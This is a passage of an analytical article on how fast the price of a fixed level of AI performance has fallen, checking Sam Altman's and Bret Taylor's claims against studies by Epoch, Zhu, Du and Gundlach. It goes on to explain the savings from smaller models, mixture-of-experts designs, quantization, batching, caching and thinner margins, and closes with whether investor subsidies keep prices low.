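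Du's rates for the cheaper tiers are well below Epoch's, mainly because Du tracks prices by market tier rather than at fixed performance. The economy model of 2026 is far better than the economy model of 2023, and Du's curves don't adjust for the improvement. Du does find a much larger fall across tiers, from $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020 to 10 cents for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. That 600-fold fall is about 4-fold a year, before adjusting for Gemini being a much better model.

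Another flaw is that Du defines the tiers partly by price. A flagship that becomes cheap enough stops being a flagship, so the average price of those that remain can't fall very far. The boundaries are also inconsistent, because Du defines GPT-4 as a flagship but also uses it as the starting point for the middle tier's decline.

Du also reports that prices began falling faster in May 2024, when GPT-4o came out and the Chinese company DeepSeek entered the market at 14 cents per million tokens. The timing is plausible, but the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. Du tried every candidate date and kept the one with the largest break, but the reported significance level (*p* = 0.005) is appropriate only for a date chosen in advance.

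Still, newer prices support the main finding about flagships. GPT-4 cost $60 per million output tokens in 2023, and so did o1 at the end of 2024. In September 2026, Willison listed OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, at $50, while the company's cheap model, GPT-6 Luna, cost 50 cents. The best model's price per token has stayed about the same for three years, while older levels of performance have become available from models that cost a hundredth as much. Customers who always buy the best model have seen little of the decline that Epoch measures.

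### Looking at the whole market

The lowest of the estimates that hold quality fixed comes from a price index for the whole market. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines benchmark scores with 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers. In its September 2026 version, the estimated price of a given quality fell by 0.73 log points a year, which means it was divided by about 2.1 (*e*^0.73) each year.

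The two studies' estimates, 2-fold and 13-fold, differ because they measure different prices. Epoch tracks the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu estimates how posted prices in general change when quality stays the same. If one company releases a much cheaper model of the same quality and the others keep their prices, Epoch's price falls sharply and Zhu's index barely changes. Epoch's approach fits Altman's claim better because he was comparing OpenAI's best value then and now, not the average of every model on offer.

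Zhu also calculated the rate of decline that statistical agencies would get with their usual method for software, which follows the price of the same product from month to month. It was only 0.10 log points, or about 10%, a year. The saving comes almost entirely from new models replacing old ones, which this method misses because it follows each model separately.

The paper's most useful result concerns test questions that leak into training data. GPQA came out in 2023, so later models may have trained on copies or discussions of its questions. Seeing the answers in training inflates a model's score. Since later models are also cheaper, leaks would make the price of fixed performance seem to fall faster than it does.

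Zhu found that removing the benchmarks suspected of leaks changed the measured price trend by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of the original figure, even though the model rankings with and without them had a correlation of 0.998. People often cite such stable rankings as evidence that leaks can't matter much, but a price index also depends on how far apart the models are. A cheap model's price is a good measure of what an expensive model's performance now costs only if the cheap model performs well enough to be a near substitute.

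The two studies use different benchmarks and methods, so this correction doesn't show that Epoch's 13-fold figure is too high by two-thirds. But the figure is approximate, and Roodman and Bye say the same of their own numbers.

Benchmark questions also differ from most paid work, which has no answer key. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article, posting as Mira, argued that the price of finished work, including retries and checking, probably falls much more slowly than 13-fold a year. Consistent with this, Zhu found that the price buyers paid per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased the number of tokens faster than the price of tokens declined. That result covers only the period for which Zhu could measure token use, and it concerns the models people were buying at the time, not the cheapest way to match an old one. Altman's claim was about "the same answer",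 so it can be true despite this objection, but a business can't use it to estimate how much its AI budget will shrink.

### Altman's and Taylor's figures on the same scale

To compare Altman's claim with these estimates, we need to convert it to the same units. Fourteen months contain 14/3 quarters, so a 1,000-fold fall means that the price shrinks each quarter by a factor of

1,000^(3/14) ≈ 4.4

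About 23% (1/4.4) of the price remains after a quarter, a fall of 77%. At Epoch's average rate of 13-fold a year, the price would fall by a factor of 13^(14/12), or about 20, over 14 months.

Bret Taylor's claim of a 100-fold price drop in 18 months, or 22-fold a year, is much closer to the measurements. As Broadband Breakfast reported his example, GPT-4 had cost $60 per million output tokens and GPT-4o now cost 60 cents. The 60-cent price belongs to GPT-4o mini, the smaller model that OpenAI released in July 2024. Epoch's price data put GPT-4o at $4.38 per million tokens after a price cut in August 2024, averaged over input and output, which would be impossible if its output cost 60 cents.

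With that correction, the example does show a 100-fold fall in price over 16 months. But the fall ended in the summer of 2024, so it isn't evidence about the 18 months before Taylor spoke. The example also compares prices per token, not per answer. Whether quality stayed the same depends on the test, since GPT-4o mini matched GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond and in mathematics but not on the general-knowledge exam in Epoch's data.

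| Estimate | Fall per quarter | Fall per year | Fall over 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du, economy models | 15% | 1.9-fold | 2.1-fold |
| Zhu, whole market at equal quality | 17% | 2.1-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Roodman and Bye, two years after a level is reached | 32% | 4.7-fold | 6-fold |
| Roodman and Bye, average | 47% | 13-fold | 20-fold |
| Taylor, 100-fold in 18 months | 54% | 22-fold | 36-fold |
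| CatalystNeuro | 57% | 30-fold | 53-fold |
| Roodman and Bye, when a level is first reached | 66% | 75-fold | 150-fold |
| Roodman and Bye, GPQA Diamond example | 67% | 81-fold | 170-fold |
| Altman in Washington, 1,000-fold in 16 months | 73% | 180-fold | 420-fold |
| Altman in New Delhi, 1,000-fold in 14 months | 77% | 370-fold | 1,000-fold |

Altman's New Delhi figure is 50 times the average fall over the same period. It is also more than six times the fall that Epoch's fastest phase would produce if it lasted all 14 months, which it doesn't. If the quarterly price decline slows evenly from 66% to 32% over two years, a newly reached level of performance gets roughly 50 to 60 times cheaper in its first 14 months.

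The gap is smaller if the fall is measured from o1's preview in September 2024 to Altman's Washington talk 18 months later. A 1,000-fold fall over that period is 68% a quarter, just above the 66% of the fastest phase. Even with these dates, the most favourable to the claim, prices would have had to fall at about the fastest phase's rate for the full 18 months.

A 1,000-fold fall in 14 months is far outside the typical range, but it is believable as a best case, because Epoch's rates are averages and the price of solving an individual problem can fall much faster, particularly if o1 could only just solve it. Altman did say "a hard problem", and he could choose from everything OpenAI had ever tested. Someone who can choose the problem, the models and the dates will find a bigger fall than someone who has to fix them in advance, and the GPQA Diamond example shows that this happens even when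 careful researchers make the choices. For a customer wondering what today's best answers will cost in 14 months, a 20- to 60-fold fall is a much better guide than 1,000-fold, provided that the cheapest model rated as adequate can actually do the customer's work.

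## What makes the same answer cheaper

The price of one answer is roughly the product of four quantities, and every source of savings reduces at least one of them:

price of an answer = tokens × computation per token × cost of computation × markup

A smaller model needs less computation per token. Better chips and software make that computation cheaper, shorter reasoning reduces the number of tokens, and competition reduces the markup. The price of an answer is the product of these four quantities, so halving each one cuts the price to one-sixteenth.

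### Smaller models that match larger ones

Computation per token depends mainly on how many *parameters* a model has, meaning the numbers that developers set by training it. A conventional model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a model half the size costs about half as much to run.

OpenAI reported in 2026 that GPT-5.5 scored 84.36% on BrowseComp, a benchmark that involves searching for obscure facts, at a total cost of $33.27. Three months later GPT-5.6 Luna scored 84.04% for $1.33, about a twenty-fifth as much. Part of the saving comes from Luna's lower price per token. According to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra matched GPT-5.5 at half the price. Terra's output tokens cost $15 per million at launch, so GPT-5.5's presumably cost $30, five times Luna's launch price of $6. The other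 factor of five must then come from using fewer tokens, or from a larger share of cheap, cached ones.

OpenAI doesn't publish parameter counts, so outsiders can't say how much smaller Luna is. They can with *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, used such models to measure how quickly the size needed for a given ability has shrunk. They defined a model's capability density as

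density = size of a reference model that performs equally well ÷ actual size

A 4-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. Training reference models of every size would have cost too much, so Xiao and colleagues trained six small ones, the largest with about 800 million parameters, and extrapolated. They fitted one curve relating a model's size to how well it predicts correct answers, and another relating that to its benchmark scores. They could then work backwards from a model's score to the size of the equivalent reference model.

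The researchers applied the method to 29 open-weight models and five benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The density of the best models doubled about every 3.3 months. Llama 1, which Meta released in February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while the densest models of 2024 reached about 3. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* reports that a later version of the study covered 51 models up to April 2025 and found a doubling time of 3.5 months. At that rate, the size of the model needed for a given score shrinks by a factor of about 11 every year.

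Xiao and colleagues credit much of the gain to more and better training data. Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion carefully cleaned ones. Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, worked less well than its reputation suggests. The researchers examined distilled models and pruned ones, which have had parts of the network removed. Only Gemma 2 9B was denser than the model it came from. The others were cheaper to run but had lost more ability than their smaller size explains, perhaps because their developers hadn't trained them for long enough.

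The doubling time is probably less reliable than it looks. The researchers also develop MiniCPM, a family of small models that includes one of the densest in the study. They acknowledge that some developers tune models to the benchmarks, which would inflate density. They tested models before the training that teaches them to follow instructions or reason at length, so the law is little help in estimating how many tokens a small model needs to solve a hard problem.

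It also doesn't extend to everything a model can do. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models on about 1,300 factual questions, many of them obscure, such as the year a little-known institution was founded. A model can't work out such facts by reasoning, so it has to store them, and earlier research estimates that it can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter. After accounting for size, Li found no significant improvement over time across 100 open-weight models. Li says this falsifies the densing law, which goes too far, because the law concerns the best models' scores on other tests. But the result does show a limit to what a small model can replace. A model a tenth the size may solve the same equation, but it will correctly answer fewer questions about obscure facts unless it can look them up.

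Prices fell faster than models shrank. Xiao and colleagues found that the price of GPT-3.5's level of performance dropped from $20 per million tokens in December 2022 to 7.5 cents in August 2024, halving about every 2.6 months. At that rate, the price falls roughly 25-fold a year, while model size falls 12-fold. If running costs are proportional to model size, other factors lowered the price about twofold a year. The researchers attribute the difference to better serving software, though thinner profit margins would have the same effect.

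### Using only part of the model

Developers can also keep a model large but use only part of it for each token. A *mixture-of-experts* model contains many separate blocks, called experts, and a routing component sends each token to a few of them. Du's example is a DeepSeek model that has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. A model that used all 671 billion would need 18 times as much computation per token.

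The saving at equal quality is smaller, since a conventional model wouldn't need 671 billion parameters to do as well. The provider must also keep all the experts in memory, even those a given token doesn't use. Still, the inactive parameters are useful. Li found that a mixture-of-experts model's total size predicted its factual knowledge better than its active size did (*R*² of 0.67 against 0.41). The design therefore provides much of a large model's knowledge at a running cost closer to a small model's.

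Gundlach and colleagues found that by November 2025, mixture-of-experts models had many of the lowest prices among open-weight models for moderate and high scores on GPQA Diamond, though conventional models were still cheaper at the lowest scores. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design, because the mixture-of-experts models were often newer and may have had better training data.

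### More tokens from the same chips

To write each token, a chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. *Quantization* stores each parameter less precisely, so there is less to read. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, 70 at 8 bits and 35 at 4 bits. When reading memory is the bottleneck, moving from 16 bits to 8 or 4 can cut the cost of a token by up to half or three quarters, but rounding too coarsely makes the answers worse.

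With *batching*, a provider serves many users from one reading of the parameters. Suppose a chip costs $3 an hour and reads 3,500 gigabytes a second. It needs a fiftieth of a second to read the 70-gigabyte model, so a single user gets 50 tokens a second, at about $17 per million tokens. If 32 users share each reading and nothing else slows the chip down, it produces 1,600 tokens a second at 52 cents per million. Real savings are smaller because the arithmetic and each user's stored context also take time. Batching was already standard when o1 came out, so only later improvements to batching could have contributed to the fall Altman described.

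*Speculative decoding* produces several tokens each time the main model's parameters are read. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single pass. If the main model accepts three and adds one of its own, that pass produces four tokens. The saving depends on how often the predictions are right. It shrinks when the provider already uses large batches, because checking predictions takes arithmetic capacity and large batches leave little to spare.

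Better chips have lowered costs more slowly. Xiao and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 2.1 years, which means it grows about 1.4-fold a year. Providers' costs also depend on the market for chips. Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices and GPU rental costs moved in opposite directions in 2026. Changes in rental costs therefore can't explain that year's change in token prices.

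### Reusing work and reasoning less

As a model reads a prompt, it computes intermediate results for every token. It keeps these in memory, in a key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token it writes. *Prompt caching* reuses the stored results for later requests that begin with the same text.

Gundlach and colleagues put the price of cached tokens at about a tenth of the normal rate. If a coding agent makes 30 requests that each start with the same 20,000 tokens of instructions, the customer pays for 600,000 tokens of instructions without caching, and the equivalent of 78,000 full-price tokens with it. Caching requires the opening text to match exactly, so OpenAI's agent software adds new material only at the end and always lists the available tools in the same order.

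Caching does little for a single hard question. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found about a twentieth as many cached tokens as ordinary input or output tokens, so they left the cached ones out. They couldn't leave them out for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, because cached tokens made up a significant part of the cost.

For a reasoning model working on one problem, writing less helps far more. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.6 for efficiency as well as success, so that the model takes "a more direct path through a task". Using a fifth as many output tokens cuts the cost of the output to a fifth. But a smaller model may need to reason for longer than a large one to reach the same answer, which offsets some of the savings from its smaller size.

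### Thinner margins

A provider can also cut prices without technical progress. If 80% of the price is margin, reducing the margin to 20% cuts the price to a quarter while the serving cost stays the same. Competition has increased. Du estimates that OpenAI's share of the market fell from 65% to 34% in the three years to early 2026. Smaller margins could explain part of the fall in what customers pay, but none of a fall in OpenAI's own costs.

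### How the savings multiply

Several moderate savings can produce a very large one. Suppose a newer model needs a tenth of the computation per token and uses a fifth as many tokens, on hardware and software that do four times as much work per dollar. The answer is then

10 × 5 × 4 = 200 times cheaper

An answer that cost $1.20 now costs 0.6 cents, a 200-fold drop. A 1,000-fold drop would require another factor of five, which could come from a higher success rate if the older model needed several attempts.

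The calculation is easy to get wrong because some of these savings include others. If the factor of ten came from a price list, it would already include the better hardware and software, and the total saving would be only 50-fold. A list price also reflects quantization, batching, speculative decoding and the provider's margin, so only changes in the number of tokens and the success rate can safely be multiplied by a change in list price.

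Other gains overlap too. Better data and distillation can make a small model good enough to replace a larger one, so a measured fall in model size already includes their effect. Newer chips are often especially fast at low-precision arithmetic, so a comparison of chips may include some of the gain from quantization.

### Separating technology from competition

Gundlach and colleagues tried to measure how much of the fall in prices came from better algorithms, better hardware and stronger competition. They released their study on 28 November 2025 and revised it in March 2026. Artificial Analysis publishes current token prices but not a full history, so they recovered old prices from copies of its pages in the Internet Archive. They combined these with Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model used on a benchmark. This gave them 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, but only 21 prices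 for 19 models on SWE-bench Verified. They also used a set of mock AIME mathematics problems.

For each benchmark they fitted the equation

log(cost of running the benchmark) = *a* + *b* × (transformed score) + *c* × (time)

The transformation makes a gain from 90% to 95% count for more than one from 50% to 55%. The coefficient *c* measures how fast the cost of a given score falls. The main results exclude any model that scored worse and cost more than an earlier one, since a customer would have had no reason to buy it.

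On this basis, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, 11.7-fold on the AIME problems and 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified. Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as 5- to 10-fold a year. The SWE-bench estimate is so uncertain that the cost there may not have fallen at all.

To remove the effect of competition, they repeated the calculation with open-weight models only. Any company with suitable chips can offer these models, so nobody should be able to charge much more than the computation costs, and prices should follow the technology more closely. They then divided by about 1.43 (1/0.7) to account for improvements in hardware, using an estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year.

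| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | AIME problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in cost, all models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Fall in cost, open-weight models | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Competition (first row ÷ second) | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| Hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Algorithms (second row ÷ hardware) | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The competition row is an approximation from Gundlach and colleagues' published results. They compared open-weight models with closed ones, whereas the first row of the table includes both.

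The two estimates for algorithms agree closely, but each is very uncertain, with 90% confidence intervals of 1.5 to 6.8 for GPQA Diamond and 1.4 to 7.9 for the AIME problems. The hardware figure is also in some doubt, because the title of the source Gundlach and colleagues cite refers to a 30% yearly improvement in performance per dollar. That is a factor of 1.3, which would raise the algorithmic estimates to about 3.5. A bigger problem is that the result depends on which models they include. When they include every open-weight model in the GPQA Diamond data, the cost falls only 1.2-fold a year, less than from the hardware improvement alone. They suggest that many developers were aiming for something other than a cheap benchmark score, such as speed.

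The remaining threefold gain, attributed to algorithms, also includes savings that are not algorithmic. Gundlach and colleagues define algorithmic progress as a reduction in the computation needed for a task, and they include better data, distillation and mixture of experts. But the same factor also includes the benefits of batching, which makes tokens cheaper without reducing the computation per token, and any cut in the margins of companies that host open-weight models. Multiplying the threefold gain by the savings from any of these techniques would therefore count those savings twice.

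A threefold gain is hard to reconcile with models that become 11 times smaller every year. Part of the explanation may be that Gundlach and colleagues count the tokens a model uses and Xiao and colleagues don't, so the density data leave out the added cost when a small model reasons at length. The two studies also cover different periods and benchmarks. To check their estimate, Gundlach and colleagues cite a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency that other researchers measured with hardware held constant. But that gain covers 2023 to 2025, so it is closer to 1.8-fold a year and suggests slower progress than their estimate does.

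Hardware is a minor factor in all of these studies. On a logarithmic scale, it accounts for about a fifth of the fall in price in Gundlach and colleagues' GPQA Diamond results and a seventh in their AIME results. Roodman and Bye found that the price of AI fell six times as fast as the price of computing, which gives a similar share. Du attributes 103.7% of the cost reduction to a residual and −0.9% to GPUs, which would mean chips made AI slightly more expensive. But the residual is everything the other terms don't explain, including thinner margins and errors in the data, so Du's result is weak evidence that chips didn't help.

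### GPT-5.6 makes itself cheaper to run

In July 2026 OpenAI said that one of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done much of the engineering in a round of cost-cutting. Working through the coding agent Codex, it rewrote and optimised the kernels that carry out the model's calculations. It looked for operations that the system could do in advance, skip or run in parallel, so that chips spent less time idle. Together with broader kernel improvements, this work reduced the total cost of serving the model by 20%.

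GPT-5.6 Sol also worked on the draft model for its own speculative decoding. It designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's size and structure, then started the training and monitored it, intervening when hardware failed or the training became unstable. The better draft model made the system more than 15% more efficient at generating tokens, on top of what speculative decoding already saved.

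OpenAI gives no figures for two other improvements. GPT-5.6 Sol analysed live traffic to find chips that were getting too much or too little work, and OpenAI says that better load balancing "dramatically reduced" its costs. The model also searched for the best batching and memory settings for different kinds of request. Engineers had relied on rules of thumb for these settings because there were too many combinations to test systematically.

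OpenAI described the kernel work as autonomous, but the next day its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) added that the work took place "within a human-led process". People evidently still set the direction, and OpenAI had invested in software to check that the new kernels calculated correctly.

A 20% cut in cost is a factor of 1.25. If the 15% gain is separate and applies to the whole serving cost, the two together make serving about 1.44 times cheaper (1.25 × 1.15). That is about as much as a year of progress in chips, and it requires no new chips. A 1,000-fold reduction would take 19 such rounds. Altman described the fall in cost in February and March, before GPT-5.6 came out, so none of this work can have contributed to it.

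### Altman's explanation

gentic.news reports that Altman credited the 1,000-fold fall to improvements "across every layer" and not to a single breakthrough. Although that article is a weak source, the explanation is consistent with his talk in Washington, where he gave part of the credit to engineers working on kernels, power and data centres. It also agrees with the research in one respect, since none of the techniques comes close to a 1,000-fold saving by itself.

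It is harder to tell whether all the layers together were enough. gentic.news names five layers, says that each contributed a factor of 2 to 5, and concludes that they multiply to 1,000. But five factors of 2 make only 32, so the factors would have to average about 4 to reach 1,000. The article gives no sources for its factors, and some of them overlap.

A more careful calculation can also reach 1,000. If models halve in size every 3.5 months, they become 16 times smaller in 14 months, while chips improve about 1.5-fold. Using a sixth as many tokens and making the serving software seven times more efficient would bring the total to about 1,000 (16 × 1.5 × 6 × 7). The sevenfold software gain is very optimistic compared with the gains OpenAI reported in July, and the calculation assumes that none of the gains overlap.

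OpenAI's prices are a stronger objection. The factors other than token savings would together make each token 168 times cheaper to produce, but the list price of output fell only about fourfold from o1 to GPT-5.2. Either OpenAI kept nearly all the savings as profit, or its flagship shrank by far less than a factor of 16. The second is more likely, because a flagship has to solve problems its predecessor couldn't.

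Measured trends also show a much smaller drop than Altman claimed. Gundlach and colleagues found a rate for open-weight models, including gains from both algorithms and hardware, that would cut the cost of reaching a fixed score about 6-fold in 14 months. For models in their highest range of GPQA Diamond scores, the rate was 31-fold a year, or about 55-fold in 14 months. The choice of problem would have to account for the rest of the claimed drop.

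Altman's list of engineers is also somewhat misleading about where the savings came from. In Xiao and colleagues' data, smaller models account for nearly four-fifths of the fall in price on a logarithmic scale. Most of the credit therefore goes to the people who prepare data and train models, rather than those who design chips or data centres. In July 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Luna matched the previous year's frontier models at about 6% of the cost per task. That 17-fold fall in a year includes the effects of improvements in every layer and a price cut that same day.

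## Whether prices will keep falling, and why bills have grown

Altman gave no number in his New Delhi forecast, but in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations* he wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI "falls about 10x every 12 months".

That rule has held up well. Epoch AI later measured an average fall of 13-fold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues gave a summary figure of 5- to 10-fold. Over 14 months, the rule amounts to a fall of about 15-fold, far short of the 1,000-fold in Altman's later claim.

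### The GPT-4o example

As an example of the rule, Altman wrote, in a passage Willison quoted on his blog, that the price per token dropped about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. OpenAI's price lists don't show a drop that large. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, and GPT-4o launched at $5 and $15. *OpenAI API Pricing*, an unofficial price guide, lists GPT-4o's later, lower price and the price of the smaller GPT-4o mini.

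| Model | Input price | Output price | Fall from GPT-4, input | Fall from GPT-4, output | Fall in weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o at launch | $5.00 | $15.00 | 6-fold | 4-fold | 5-fold |
| GPT-4o after a price cut | $2.50 | $10.00 | 12-fold | 6-fold | 9-fold |
| GPT-4o mini | $0.15 | $0.60 | 200-fold | 100-fold | 143-fold |

The last column counts input three times as heavily as output, as Epoch's first study did. GPT-4o mini's figure is very close to 150, so Altman probably meant that model and left out "mini". Bret Taylor made the same slip in Barcelona a year later.

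Altman's rule of a tenfold yearly fall in price is sounder than the example he chose, and neither model illustrates it well. GPT-4o's launch price works out to a fall of about 4-fold a year, which understates the progress because GPT-4o was a better model than GPT-4. GPT-4o mini's works out to about 41-fold, which overstates the progress because the small model didn't match GPT-4 on everything.

Altman was less careful in July 2025, when Fortune (2025) quoted him saying it looked as though "we're about to deliver on 'intelligence too cheap to meter.'" Less than a year later, he was telling audiences that his customers had a serious problem with cost.

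### Price changes since February 2026

The forecast has been most accurate for the cheaper models. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026 in three versions named, from most to least powerful, Sol, Terra and Luna. On 30 July it cut Luna's price by 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, and Terra's by 20%, to $2 and $12. Sol's price stayed the same. The cuts came only three weeks after the launch, although price cuts often take months, as Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) pointed out.

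OpenAI said it was passing on efficiency gains. The gains it quantified would cut the cost of producing a token by a factor of at most about 1.44, but Luna's price fell fivefold. The remaining factor of about 3.5 must have come from improvements OpenAI didn't quantify or from a thinner margin. Axios also suggests a commercial motive, since cheaper Chinese open-weight models had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to show that their own models were worth the extra money.

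OpenAI cut prices again on 22 September. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Luna cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, and that a spokesperson had confirmed the prices were permanent. In less than three months, OpenAI's price for its cheapest current model had fallen 10-fold on input and 12-fold on output, and the newer model was also better. Few people would have predicted that in February, although the fall was from a high starting price that OpenAI had set itself.

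The cuts also put OpenAI's prices in the same range as those of its Chinese competitors. In Franzen's comparison, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash cost $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output outside peak hours, slightly more than GPT-6 Luna. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash cost more than Luna for input, at $0.14, and less for output, at $0.28.

Prices for frontier models rose for most of the year. gentic.news reported that GPT-5.5 cost twice as much as GPT-5.4, and GPT-6 Astra cost even more. *Flagship models*, on OpenAI's developer site, lists the prices of the two Astra models.

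| OpenAI flagship | Released | Input price | Output price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | $1.75 | $14 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | $2.50 | $15 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | $5.00 | $30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (promotional price) | July 2026 | $4.00 | $20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $10.00 | $50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $8.00 | $40 |

The output price of OpenAI's flagship nearly tripled in the year after GPT-5.2 came out, and the input price rose more than fourfold. This is the opposite of what Altman promised the journalists in New Delhi, if his promise is taken literally.

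But the comparison may be unfair because the product lines have changed. TestingCatalog reported that OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 alongside GPT-5.2 Pro, which cost $21 per million input tokens and $168 per million output tokens. An OpenAI help page lists GPT-6 Astra as "GPT-6 Pro" and GPT-6 Sol, which costs $2 and $10, as plain "GPT-6". If these names show which model replaced which, the Pro model's output price fell by 70%, while the standard model's output price fell by 29% and its input price rose slightly. Whether OpenAI's best model became more expensive or cheaper in 2026 therefore depends on which 2025 model is counted as its best.

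Price competition reached flagship models in November. On the 9th, Anthropic, OpenAI's main American rival, released Claude Fable 5.2. The product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists prices of $8 for input and $40 for output, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, noted that this undercut GPT-6 Astra by 20% at a time when professionals seemed quick to change models over cost. Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices as Fable 5.2.

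The two models' bills still differed. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multistep professional work, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). OpenAI sells Astra, and Fable's results exclude nine tasks that were handed over to a fallback model, but these caveats are unlikely to account for a 20-fold difference in cost.

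GPT-6.2 Astra also beat GPT-6 Astra on that exam at less than a third of the cost. A fall of two-thirds in eleven weeks is roughly what Epoch measured for levels of performance that models had only just reached. GPT-6.2 Astra's tokens were only 20% cheaper, so most of the saving must have come from using fewer tokens or a larger share of cached ones. In September, OpenAI had similarly defended GPT-6 Astra's high price by saying that the model finished tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries.

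### When the savings stop mattering

Past price declines may not continue, and Epoch found that the price of a given level of performance falls more slowly the longer that level has been available. A slowdown would matter little to most customers, because simple answers already cost so little. A 1,000-token response from GPT-6 Luna costs a twentieth of a cent, so a thousand of them cost 50 cents. Another tenfold cut would save 45 cents, which would change few customers' plans. The savings that matter are on work that only expensive models can do, where prices are still falling quickly.

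### Who covers the losses

A more serious worry is that today's prices are artificially low. *AI's Affordability Crisis (2026), on DSHR's Blog*, accuses AI companies of following "the drug-dealer's algorithm", in which the first dose is free. It argues that investors' money keeps prices low until customers can't do without the product, and that companies then raise prices enough to earn the investors a return.

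Sevilla and colleagues provide figures to test this. They estimated what OpenAI earned and spent from August to December 2025, while GPT-5 was its flagship. The figures cover everything OpenAI sold during those four months because the researchers couldn't isolate a single model.

| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Computing for inference | $4 billion |
| Staff, excluding research and development | $1 billion |
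| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | $0.2 billion |
| Research and development in the four months before launch | $5 billion |

OpenAI thus took in about $2 billion more than it spent on running the models, a gross margin of around 30%. The other operating costs used up nearly all of that, and a revenue-sharing agreement with Microsoft probably pushed the company into a loss, so nothing was left to pay for developing GPT-5.

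These estimates are educated guesses from press reports, and Epoch discloses that it has commercial relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic. But the estimates indicate fairly clearly that customers as a group were paying more than it cost to compute their answers, and that investors were subsidizing research.

The $4 billion also includes computing for free ChatGPT users, which Sevilla and colleagues put at 40–50% of the total, so inference for paying customers cost $2 billion to $2.4 billion. If nearly all the revenue came from those customers, the margin on serving them was at least 60%. OpenAI was mainly subsidizing free users and future models, not companies buying tokens.

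The costs in the table add up to $10.7 billion, so OpenAI's revenue would have had to be about 80% higher to remove the subsidy. Including Microsoft's share of about 20%, it would have had to be about 2.2 times as high. If OpenAI had achieved this by raising every price 2.2-fold, without losing any customers, prices would have returned to their original level in less than four months at Epoch's average rate of decline.

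That calculation ignores the customers who would leave if prices doubled. It also uses averages, and a heavy user on a flat monthly subscription may receive far more computing than the fee covers, so could face a steep price rise. But a subsidy of this size is much too small to explain a 13-fold yearly fall in prices.

Anthropic's finances support the same conclusion. The venture capitalist Tunguz writes that in 2024 Anthropic spent $1.94 on computing for every dollar of revenue, so it was selling below cost. By mid-December 2025 it was projecting a gross margin of about 40%, according to Sevilla and colleagues. Tunguz also quotes Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who said that Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million per megawatt of computing, against a cost of $10 million to $15 million. Margins improved while the price of a fixed level of performance was falling,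 so growing losses cannot have caused the fall.

The LessWrong essay *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* takes this view. One commenter on the essay estimated that a provider might need to charge $10 to $25 per million output tokens to break even on requests with a million tokens of context, which are unusually expensive to serve. Claude Opus 4.7 cost $25 per million output tokens at the time, so its price would roughly have covered the cost of even these requests.

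The drug-dealer comparison also works only if customers are hooked on one supplier, and so far they aren't. Anyone with suitable chips can keep running existing open-weight models. If investors lost patience, the most likely result would be fewer new models to undercut the old ones, so prices for newly reached levels of performance would fall more slowly.

But individual promotions end. Another commenter on the LessWrong essay noted that DeepSeek was charging $0.87 per million output tokens for its V4 Pro model, a 75% discount that was due to expire at the end of May. Franzen's September comparison lists the same model at $1.98 outside peak hours and $3.96 at peak times, roughly two to four and a half times the promotional price.

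### The price of not waiting

DeepSeek charges twice as much at peak hours because chips that sit idle at night are fully booked during the day. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) reported that shortages of computing power could keep AI companies from meeting demand. Altman had warned in Washington that prices could rise for this reason.

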